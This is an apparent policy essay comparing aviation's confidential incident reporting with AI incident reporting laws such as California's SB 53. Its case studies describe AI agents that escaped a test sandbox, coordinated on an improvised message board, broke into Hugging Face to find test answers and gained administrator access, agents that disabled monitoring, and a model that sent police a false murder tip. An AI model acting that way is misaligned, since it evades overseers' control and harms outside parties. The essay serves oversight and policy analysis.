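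NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement* to the White House budget office, it projected about 126,000 a year. The contract for processing them costs roughly $3 million a year, or about $24 a report. The total is a fifth of the budget of CAISI, the federal AI evaluation office.

### When the FAA waives the penalty

The captain gets two kinds of protection. A federal regulation stops the FAA from using her report, or anything derived from it, as evidence against her, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. But the FAA might learn about her mistake from a controller. It can then still find that she broke a rule, but its policy is to impose no fine and no licence suspension if she meets four conditions:

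1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct showing that she lacks the qualifications or competence to fly.
3. No FAA enforcement action has found her in violation of aviation law or regulations in the five years before the event.
4. She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

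The returned strip is her proof that she meets the fourth condition. If there is a finding against her this time, she can't get another waiver for five years, so she can't rely on the system to excuse repeated mistakes.

These promises bind only the FAA. An airline that found out from another source could still discipline her, which is one reason airlines have their own schemes.

### The airlines' own programmes

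NASA expects about 85% of its reports to come through airlines, which forward copies of reports their staff have already made. Many of these staff report through Aviation Safety Action Programs, which airlines run by agreement with the FAA and usually a union. A committee with a representative from each party decides whether to accept a report. If it does, the employee may need extra training but normally faces no penalty from the FAA or the airline. Committees generally reject reports that involve crimes, drugs or alcohol, falsification, or intentional disregard for safety.

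The committee knows who made the report, so it can retrain that person and fix a local problem quickly, but employees have to trust the committee's members. NASA's system requires less trust and can warn every airline at once.

Small operators can share a reporting programme. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) had 292 participating members in the first half of 2025 (ACSF, *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review*, 2025) and recorded 2,079 reports that year (ACSF, *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*). That is about seven per member, too few for most of them to spot a pattern on their own.

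### Why give up the chance to punish?

Imagine that 100 pilots a year misread the same confusing chart, and the FAA catches five of them. If it punishes those five, the other 95 will probably keep quiet. If it promises not to punish honest mistakes, perhaps 60 will report the problem and someone will redraw the chart. The FAA has given up five penalties that would have done little good, because nobody chooses to misread a chart. (The fear of a penalty might make some pilots read more carefully, so the cost isn't zero.)

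People who made a mistake also know things about it that would not appear in an enforcement file. In a report reprinted in NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), a private pilot admitted straying half a mile into controlled airspace near Monterey for about a minute, after calling controllers at least four times without an answer. The pilot blamed a poor choice of route and radio reception that had been bad along that stretch of coast for years, and suggested putting a transceiver on a nearby ridge. A fine might have taught the pilot to choose a better route, but it would not have improved radio reception for other pilots.

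The argument against punishment is much weaker for deliberate violations, because penalties can deter them. Most systems therefore aim for what aviation calls a "just culture", which excuses honest errors but not gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The EU combines this approach with mandatory reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incidents involving AI agents, cites the EU's aviation rules as evidence that regulators can require reports without punishing the people who make them.

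The FAA now offers organisations similar protection in return for sharing safety information. In October 2026 it finalised an order that generally exempts safety information from freedom of information requests if it is shared through a government-industry team (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). The order excludes reckless conduct, falsification and possible crimes.

### Nuclear power and medicine

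American nuclear workers can take safety concerns directly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects the plants. The commission can order a dangerous plant to shut down, a power NASA doesn't have over airlines. A federal statute forbids employers to retaliate against workers for speaking up, but it doesn't protect workers from punishment for their own mistakes, so it helps an engineer whose managers are ignoring a cracked pipe more than one who caused the crack.

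Medicine has copied aviation more closely. Most hospitals have incident reporting systems, and a 2005 American law keeps many of the reports confidential. The effect of these systems on patients is hard to show. The US health department's inspector general found in 2012 that hospital systems captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Sick people also deteriorate for many reasons, so staff may not recognise an error as the cause, whereas a plane crash is obvious. If a hospital improves its reporting, recorded incidents will rise even if real harm falls.

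It is also hard to prove how much confidential reporting has improved aviation safety. NASA says the reports it collects contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical parts of a flight, but it accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but engines, simulators and collision warnings have also improved. The best evidence is individual fixes, such as the repainted X, where a report plainly led to a change.

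### What voluntary reports leave out

NASA received 65,656 reports in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023, an increase of about 60%. Air traffic had recovered from the pandemic, and people may have become more willing to report, so the increase doesn't mean that flying became 60% more dangerous. NASA called the 2023 surge a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. The Air Charter Safety Foundation called a fall in its own reports encouraging, though it also worried that members might be tired of reporting. The number of reports alone doesn't show whether either interpretation is right.

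Defenders reply that the system is meant to show why things go wrong, and that radar and flight data are better for measuring how often they do. This is a good answer as long as nobody uses the number of reports as a safety score. A company that did would give its managers a reason to discourage reporting.

NASA doesn't verify the reports, and it can't make anyone act on them. In the same newsletter as the Monterey report, a controller described a near-collision by Teterboro airport in New Jersey and was "absolutely begging" someone to change the approach, which controllers had complained about for years. Pilots also filed reports about the Boeing 737 MAX between its two fatal crashes, and the plane stayed in service.

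The objection that immunity protects careless people has some force, because carelessness is often inadvertent, but the courts have read the requirement that a violation be inadvertent quite strictly. In 1979 an airline captain landed a Boeing 737 at the wrong airport in Wyoming and then filed a report with NASA. In *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982) a federal appeals court ruled that the report did not save him from a suspension. The court compared a person who turns and spills a cup of coffee, which is inadvertent, with one who puts the cup on the edge of a table and it spills. The second spill is not inadvertent, even though the person didn't want it, because they chose where to put the cup.

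The waiver also excludes accidents, so it doesn't protect anyone whose carelessness causes a crash. Some careless pilots will still escape a suspension they deserved. That seems a fair trade for learning about hazards that endanger careful pilots too.

### One author among thirty

The engineer's colleague left a working password in the water-supply simulation, which let the model reach a real machine. Aviation's system is meant for people like him. Suppose he belongs to a safety team of 30, five companies have such teams, and he reports his mistake to a body that collects AI reports as NASA collects aviation ones.

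The analysts remove his name, his company and the date, but they still have to explain that someone building a fake water utility copied a password from a live system. Perhaps six of the 30 build simulations, two of them worked on this one, and only he was there when the connection was cut, so his manager would recognise him at once. His company could also use its own models to compare the report's style with his internal messages. The captain in Los Angeles is much harder to identify because airline and air taxi pilots sent NASA 4,695 reports in February 2026 alone.

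*Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests leaving stories out of standardised reports and using categories broad enough that each contains enough cases. If all 150 people on the five teams filed two reports a year, 30 categories would hold an average of ten reports each. The category "working password in a test environment" would hide the person who filed the report fairly well, and the other four companies would know what to look for. This wouldn't work for a subtler failure. If a model had learned to recognise tests from the way testers named their files, "model detected test" would be nearly useless to another company, and the useful details would point to the person who filed the report.

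The receiving body could delay publication until a second company reported something similar, or warn all five companies privately without mentioning a report. But delay can do harm, and under either method a manager who already knows about the incident could still identify the person who reported it. So a confidential system for AI would also need a law against retaliation.

It is also unclear what protection anyone could offer an AI engineer who reports a problem. The FAA can waive a pilot's suspension because it controls the pilot's licence. The engineer has no such licence and fears punishment by his employer, so a promise not to punish him would have to come from the company, as it does in the airlines' own programmes, or from a law that binds the company.

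A state could waive the company's fine instead, but that is harder to justify. Justin Philip Flores, a reader commenting on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the summer's escapes from test environments. He also pointed out that controllers can see an aircraft's mistake on radar even if the pilot doesn't report it. A pilot therefore has good reason to file a report before the FAA calls, while an AI company may reasonably expect that nobody will discover its mistake.

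### Does AI development resemble aviation?

AI development clearly meets only one of the conditions that helped aviation: similar things keep going wrong. Besides the Hugging Face attack, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* mentions agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Flores described an earlier escape at the Chinese company Alibaba. Its researchers mentioned the escape as an anecdote in a much longer paper, and the press missed it for months. Like the near miss before TWA 514, it could have warned other companies.

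Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so there are few similar operators. But thousands of businesses use AI agents and make comparable mistakes with passwords and permissions. A system that included them would receive more reports and make it harder to identify who wrote them, though it would provide less information about unreleased models.

AI companies share an interest in safety, but it is weaker than in aviation. A disaster at one company could bring strict regulation on all of them, just as one airline's crash frightens every airline's passengers. But a company that describes a model's failure in detail may show competitors how it trained the model. Pilots also have a more direct reason to care about a faulty runway, because they may soon have to land on it.

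No organisation that might receive AI incident reports yet has NASA's standing. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI systems in use, stresses that aviation separates operators, regulators and investigators. It warns that without this separation, companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. California's Office of Emergency Services would be a poor choice because it works for a state that can fine the companies. CAISI is more suitable because it can't fine anyone, but it depends on the companies' cooperation to test their models and might hesitate to publish something that embarrassed them.

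### Proposals for an AI version

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published a proposal for a voluntary federal hub inspired partly by NASA's system. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) recommends that the hub's forms allow a lot of detail but require very little, and that contributors be able to reveal their identity only to hub staff. This is the proposal closest to what the colleague needs.

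*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center to help outside researchers report flaws in AI models. A researcher who finds a flaw in one company's model often tells only that company, even if other companies' models have the same flaw, or tells nobody for lack of legal protection. The center would send each report to every company affected.

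The most developed industry plan is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, Hugging Face and other companies published as a draft in August 2026. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report some near misses, as well as any AI system that enters someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects a problem. The company would send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days and explain its repairs within 90 days. A preliminary public account would follow within 30 days where appropriate.

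NASA's system relies on voluntary reports and excludes accidents, but the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites it as a model and describes it as a way to analyse accidents. An Nvidia executive similarly compared the logs of AI agents to flight recorders. SAFE looks more like a crash investigation run by the airlines than like NASA's system. The proposal offers companies no legal protection for what they disclose, and governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

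Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official who once reported his own airspace violation to NASA, objects in the CircleID article that SAFE has no neutral public body to receive reports. He wants the reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public by default, with narrow exceptions that the company involved can't decide alone. Public lessons would help developers outside the alliance, but the engineer's colleague would still have to tell his manager about the password first, because under SAFE the company reports the incident.

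## When the company itself must report an incident

A company that wants to hide a failure can stay out of a voluntary scheme such as SAFE. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report their worst incidents to the state, and New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted similar rules. Anyone drafting such a law must decide which events count, how soon the company must report them, who receives the report, whether the public learns of it, and what the recipient can do in response.

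The events a reporting law covers matter most, because even a very short deadline is useless if the law doesn't cover the event. For example, California officials decided that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face.

### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. In the text that AGORA reproduces, two are tampering with a model's weights and loss of control of a model, which count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The last is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

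Only the deception heading covers near misses. If a spy steals a model's weights, the developer doesn't have to report the theft under the weights heading until somebody gets hurt, and by then it is probably too late to recover the weights.

The exception for evaluations makes sense. Developers deliberately design tests that encourage cheating to find out whether their models will do it. If they had to report to the state every time a model cheated in such a test, they would have a reason to make the tests less likely to elicit cheating.

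SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report to the state can be very short. It needs the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. A developer that learns more later may amend its report, but the law doesn't explicitly require it to.

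The California Office of Emergency Services must review these reports, but it doesn't have to review reports from members of the public. It may pass company reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The reporting section gives it no power to demand a company's logs or to stop a test.

The public gets an anonymised summary once a year, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, the report by Newsom's expert group had raised the more open idea of a public registry of AI incidents, like those for aviation and medicines.

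### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned off. During the testing, AI agents escaped from an environment that should have had no internet access and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

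- **Late May:** a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **July 5:** OpenAI opened a security investigation after the agents' activity had caused an outage. It made repairs and resumed the tests.
- **July 9 to 13:** agents started using outside services and then broke into Hugging Face.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it.
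- **July 19:** an alert at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity. The same day, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.
- **July 20:** OpenAI connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face.
- **July 21:** OpenAI told the public.

The victim therefore detected the attack and disclosed it first. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had closed the holes and informed law enforcement but didn't know whose model was responsible. Hugging Face had the most urgent need to understand the attacker, but it had to work without OpenAI's records for at least four days after that announcement.

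OpenAI says that its own monitoring alerted it to the incident and that it then notified Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI itself claimed to have learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The difference matters for a law like SB 53, whose deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident.

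It is also hard to say when a large company has discovered something. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 investigation did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' messages, although one of its teams had seen some of this in May. If that team's knowledge counted as the company's, and the event was reportable, a 15-day deadline would have passed around June 10, a month before the attack. If the 15 days ran from July 20, the deadline would have been August 4, two weeks after OpenAI made the incident public.

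### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Nobody appears to have been physically injured, so the incident doesn't fall under SB 53's categories for model weights and loss of control. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its models, but loss of control alone doesn't qualify under the law.

The attack seems to fit SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk better in the type of conduct than in the amount of harm. The agents engaged in two of the three types of conduct the definition lists: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading their developer's control. But Hugging Face found unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, which falls far short of $1 billion in damage.

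The deception heading is the closest fit, though two questions remain. If the agents faked their activity logs to hide from OpenAI's monitoring, that would count as deceiving their developer.

One question is whether the exception for evaluations applies. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes further than the statute in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exception applies only under the deception heading, so a developer whose model killed someone during a test would still have to report it. Even under that heading, the evaluation must be "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to measure whether models could exploit flaws in software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. A lawyer for the company could reply that a hacking test prompts a model to defeat controls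 of every kind, but that argument seems weak when the controls belong to the people running the test.

The other question is whether the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that capable agents could now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human had directed. But the agents were trying to get the answers to a test and apparently weren't trying to hurt anyone. SB 53 doesn't specify how large an increase has to be to count as material, or what baseline to measure it against.

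State officials decided that the hack did not meet the threshold, and a spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company" reportable. That is a reasonable basis for excluding the theft of a password from an AI company's payroll department, but a much weaker one for excluding an attack that the company's own models carried out.

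The state's conclusion is defensible, mainly because the requirement of increased catastrophic risk is vague. But that vagueness would also let a less cautious company stay silent about an incident that a cautious one would report. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the stricter bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have covered the attack.

A later event may fit the deception heading better. According to the state's complaint, as summarised in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The exception for evaluations would presumably not apply, because this was internal use. It is unknown whether OpenAI also sent a report to the state, because such reports are confidential.

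### What outsiders could find out

OpenAI had no duty to publish anything, so it chose what to disclose and when. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were demanding more details. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions. The technical report came out on August 26, five weeks after the first disclosure.

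OpenAI did release some information sooner. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) updated its original announcement to say that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and that it was notifying the owners of affected services. It found these cases by going back through its records, so a less thorough review might have missed them.

METR and Redwood Research published their investigation on the same day as OpenAI's report. Their access was more limited than the 18-day window suggests. According to a passage reprinted by beSpacific (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and focused on July 7 to 13. The earlier incidents during training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems were out of scope. So the investigators couldn't establish who at OpenAI knew what in late May, which would matter most for a reporting deadline. They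 said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

METR had asked for much more in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed that companies log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers could run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. Such investigations could take months, so METR suggested starting with narrower ones to establish the basic facts.

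Attorneys general from a coalition of 15 states also demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The press release says that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model. OpenAI says the model was an internal prototype that it never meant to release, so the officials seem to have gotten a basic fact wrong.

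### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The first page of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta says OpenAI broke it by misleading the public about its safeguards and testing dangerous models without enough monitoring. Public nuisance law traditionally covers harms such as a factory poisoning a town's air. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

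He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, Boone reported. He also wants each defendant to pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

The most striking allegation is that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A court could instead count each person OpenAI misled as a violation, which would make the total far larger. A court order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

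Bonta also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation and its stronger safeguards, and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Other developers have had similar incidents, but that is no defence to a charge of misleading the public about one's own safeguards. OpenAI did not mention the figure of 80 or the subpoenas in its statement. No court has yet tested the allegations.

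Whoever wins, the case shows that investigating is harder without a report to start from. Bonta had to ask for records of events he didn't know about, and the two sides could then argue over how much he was entitled to see. If the law had required a report of each escape, he could have started with a list, and leaving an escape off it would have been a violation. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for one unreported incident is also 400 times the penalty for a single violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

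### A false tip about a murder

The event Anthropic disclosed on October 9, 2026 was far less dangerous, and SB 53 didn't cover it either. In July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages as part of an automated test. It came across a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the police tip form, claiming it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

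The tip, dated July 18, was marked as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police still criticised Anthropic for taking two months to detect and report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The public found out almost 12 weeks after the tip. In that time, a more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

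The same report described models that exploited flaws in outside servers and got around restrictions on paid data. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

The false tip doesn't fit any of the four categories of incident in SB 53. The model may also fall below the law's threshold of 10^26 training operations, because Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models. Below that threshold, California encourages companies to report but doesn't require it. The Philadelphia police most needed to know, so a confidential report to an emergency office in California would have helped little unless someone there had passed it on.

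### Telling the victim

OpenAI has proposed that developers should have to give prompt written notice to parties affected by certain security breaches (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The duty would apply when a model, during development or evaluation, gets past another organisation's security controls without authorisation and accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information to a material extent.

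This would have covered Hugging Face. The notice might not have arrived any sooner than OpenAI's voluntary call, since OpenAI couldn't notify anyone before it knew about the incident. A duty to notify would be more useful to victims who haven't noticed an attack, or when the developer is less willing to admit what happened.

The Philadelphia police would probably have received no notice under the proposal, because anyone can fill in a public tip form and the model didn't get past any security controls. The proposal also leaves out attacks by models already on sale, unless they happen during an evaluation, and doesn't require the company to tell the government. OpenAI says it supports federal reporting of other serious incidents, but in September it was still working out which ones.

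In the meantime, OpenAI has set up a voluntary system for reporting misalignment, meaning cases in which a model pursues a goal in ways that go against what people intended. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, explains which cases the company will disclose and what each report will contain. OpenAI published six reports with it, covering the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally.

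Six is far fewer than the 80 or more losses of control in Bonta's complaint. The two numbers may measure different things over different periods, and many of the 80 may have been trivial or similar to each other. But OpenAI decides which cases the public sees, and outsiders can't check how representative they are.

### Other laws

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Greenberg Traurig lists four kinds of critical safety incident under the law, which closely follow California's. According to Wilson Sonsini, both the Illinois law and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2028, as the start date for the Illinois duties.

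| Law | Applies from | Events | Deadline | Who receives reports or enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | The four kinds above | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; police or similar for the 24-hour notice |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | January 2027 | Much the same as California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
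| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2028 | Much the same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The state emergency agency and attorney general; police or similar for the 24-hour notice |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025 | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, infrastructure or fundamental rights; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
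| Great American AI Act (House draft of June 2026) | Not law | Modelled on the three state laws | A national rule would replace the states' deadlines | State attorneys general would share enforcement |

The shorter American deadlines would have made no difference to the Hugging Face case. If the attack falls outside California's definitions, it probably falls outside those of New York and Illinois too, and then the company would not have to report it, whether the deadline was 72 hours or 15 days. The House draft would have the same weakness if Congress copied the definitions.

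Illinois does improve on California's rule for when the reporting period starts. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A company therefore can't delay the deadline until its lawyers finish investigating. But early reports will often be wrong. On July 20, OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face but not how many other services they had used. An early report is most useful if the law also requires a fuller one later.

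The European rules come closest to covering the attack. Companies that signed the Code of Practice have five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and the Code specifically mentions cyberattacks. Counting from July 20, OpenAI would have had until July 25. There is some doubt about whether the rules apply, because the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. The Act also mainly regulates models on the EU market, and an unreleased prototype did most of the damage, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not described as an internal prototype, also took part.

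### How low to set the threshold

A low reporting threshold lets officials learn from near misses. California's law mostly requires companies to report events that have already hurt people, which will often be in the news. None of the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack counted as harmful by that standard. If OpenAI had been required to report unauthorised internet access in late May, someone outside the company could have asked why the tests were continuing.

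More reports will help only if someone has the time to read them and the authority to respond. In May, two months before the attack, METR published a report on 44 incidents at major developers in which AI agents had acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide what they had done. Officials could have read about the pattern then.

The available numbers don't support the usual objection to a low threshold, which is that officials would get more reports than they could handle. Suppose California's law covers eight companies, the top of Brookings' estimate, and each loses control of its agents 80 times a year. That makes 640 reports a year, or about 12 a week. If an expert spent two full days on each, the state would need about six experts. NASA handles well over 100,000 aviation reports a year, though it does much less work on most of them.

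The number would grow quickly if companies ran more agents or if the law counted every forbidden action. Hugging Face's attackers took roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days, too many to report separately. A law should therefore count a connected series of actions as one incident. Officials would also need a way to sort reports. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and others, lists the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It also says the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

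Security is a more serious worry. A collection of reports on how models escape would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments, and a state emergency office may be easier to break into than an AI company. California already exempts the reports from public records requests. A first report could also leave out the technique, as SB 53's "short and plain statement" allows, and the company could tell the maker of the faulty software directly, as OpenAI did in July. Officials who needed technical details could inspect them at the company instead of keeping a copy.

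A duty to report what a company discovers can also discourage it from looking. OpenAI found some of its agents' other intrusions only by searching its old records. A competitor with poor monitoring would have fewer incidents to report and might look safer. KQED pointed out in July that other developers' silence didn't prove they had had no incidents, and Meta has since disclosed some of its own. A low reporting threshold makes this worse, because each improvement in monitoring then produces more paperwork and bad publicity.

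A high threshold doesn't remove the problem, since a company that isn't looking may also miss the early signs of something much worse. It would be better to require companies to look, as Lehane's proposal does by including a duty to monitor models for misaligned behaviour. Illinois requires large developers to hire independent auditors to assess their internal controls and compliance with the law. These auditors could check whether a company had missed or hidden any incidents. California has no such check, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement there will depend on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Fines could also be much higher for failing to monitor than for reporting late, so that a company fares best if it finds its own mistake and admits it.

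Two levels of reporting would probably work best. Companies would have a few days to report any case in which a model got into an outside system without permission or got around its developer's controls in a way that could have caused serious harm. This would apply even if nobody was hurt and even during a test, unless the test was designed to produce exactly that behaviour and the model stayed within the test. Companies would also notify anyone affected, including those whose security the model hadn't breached, such as the Philadelphia police. Lesser escapes could go into the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers already send California every three months.

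Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face within days of linking the attack to its own agents, and probably also the unauthorised internet access in May. The false murder tip would have gone to the police promptly and to the state in the next summary. Officials would still have to judge what "could have caused serious harm" means, but they would have the facts of each case. Under SB 53, the company makes that judgement when it decides whether to report.

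Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". But the yearly review that the law requires covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, so the legislature would have to take up any change to the list of critical safety incidents separately.

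## The argument for letting AI companies help write the law

An earlier draft of SB 53 would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The July 2025 version required developers to report any loss of control that damaged property. It also required them to report any model that deceived them to get around monitoring, except in a test designed to produce that deception. The reports would have gone to the attorney general, who can sue, instead of to an emergency office. By September legislators had narrowed both definitions. The Assembly privacy committee's September 2025 analysis lists 13 ways they had cut back the bill and gives "opposition concerns" as the reason. All the opponents listed by the committee were business groups.

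The argument for letting AI companies help write the law has four premises. First, companies have technical knowledge that officials lack. Second, rules written without that knowledge demand the impossible or miss the real danger. Third, companies comply better with rules they helped to shape. Fourth, officials can allow for the companies' self-interest, so the public gets the advice without most of the bias.

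### Knowledge and the mistakes it prevents

Companies know more about their unreleased models than anyone else. The experts who advised Governor Newsom in 2025 accepted this, but they compared AI companies to the tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. The comparison supports making AI companies hand over their evidence, but not letting them choose the words of the law, because legislators can demand test results and still write the rules themselves.

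Industry input catches mistakes. An early version of SB 53 would have required large developers to publish "in specific detail" how they protect their model weights. In a letter quoted in the committee's July analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups compared this to a bank putting the location of its security cameras online. The objection was reasonable, and the final law requires less detail. The groups also said that a developer can't report incidents involving a system that another company has modified and now controls. An official who had never worked with these models could easily have missed this problem.

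But companies mostly look for the mistakes that cost them money. They have little reason to search a bill for gaps that would let a dangerous incident go unreported, and the final SB 53 had such a gap. People outside the industry also have expertise. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model can train its safeguards away. That is a good technical reason to report a theft before anyone gets hurt.

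### Compliance and self-interest

There is little evidence that companies comply better with AI rules they helped to shape. Anthropic supported SB 53 and says it already did most of what the law requires, so its compliance would be weak evidence that consulting it made a difference. A company may also comply readily with a rule it shaped because it made the rule easy. Consultation didn't win over the Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, which still opposed the bill after the September cuts unless legislators amended it further. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a fine.

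Officials can discount some of what companies tell them. In the same September letter, the trade groups argued that AI whistleblowers did not need special protection because laws such as Sarbanes-Oxley already protected people who report "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety". Officials could see that this was wrong by reading Sarbanes-Oxley, which covers fraud. They would find it much harder to check a company's claim that it needs more than 15 days to investigate an incident, because the evidence is inside the company.

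Rivalry between companies helps officials check what companies tell them. The trade groups warned that their members disagreed on some points and that legislators could accidentally give some of them a competitive advantage. An official who hears from one company that a rule is unworkable can ask a competitor whether it already follows the rule. This works badly when every company wants the same thing, such as lower fines.

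### Six kinds of industry input

Companies can take part in lawmaking in several ways, listed here from the least control to the most:

1. Public comment. A company writes a letter, and officials may ignore it, as California's legislators ignored the request for 60 days.
2. Testimony. The company chooses its witness and examples, but legislators can ask awkward questions in public and hear from critics the same day.
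3. Codifying voluntary commitments. Legislators turn what companies have already promised into law. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, described SB 53 in these terms. The companies in effect set the level of the rule before anyone drafts it.
4. Technical standards. The law refers to standards or best practice, and specialists work out the details, often on committees where companies supply many of the members. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", among other standards.
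5. Joint drafting. Companies comment on successive drafts and meet the people writing them, as they did with the EU's Code of Practice.
6. The company's own draft. A company writes a bill and gives it to legislators, who can edit it. An office with few staff gets a finished text for free, but may not notice what the company left out.

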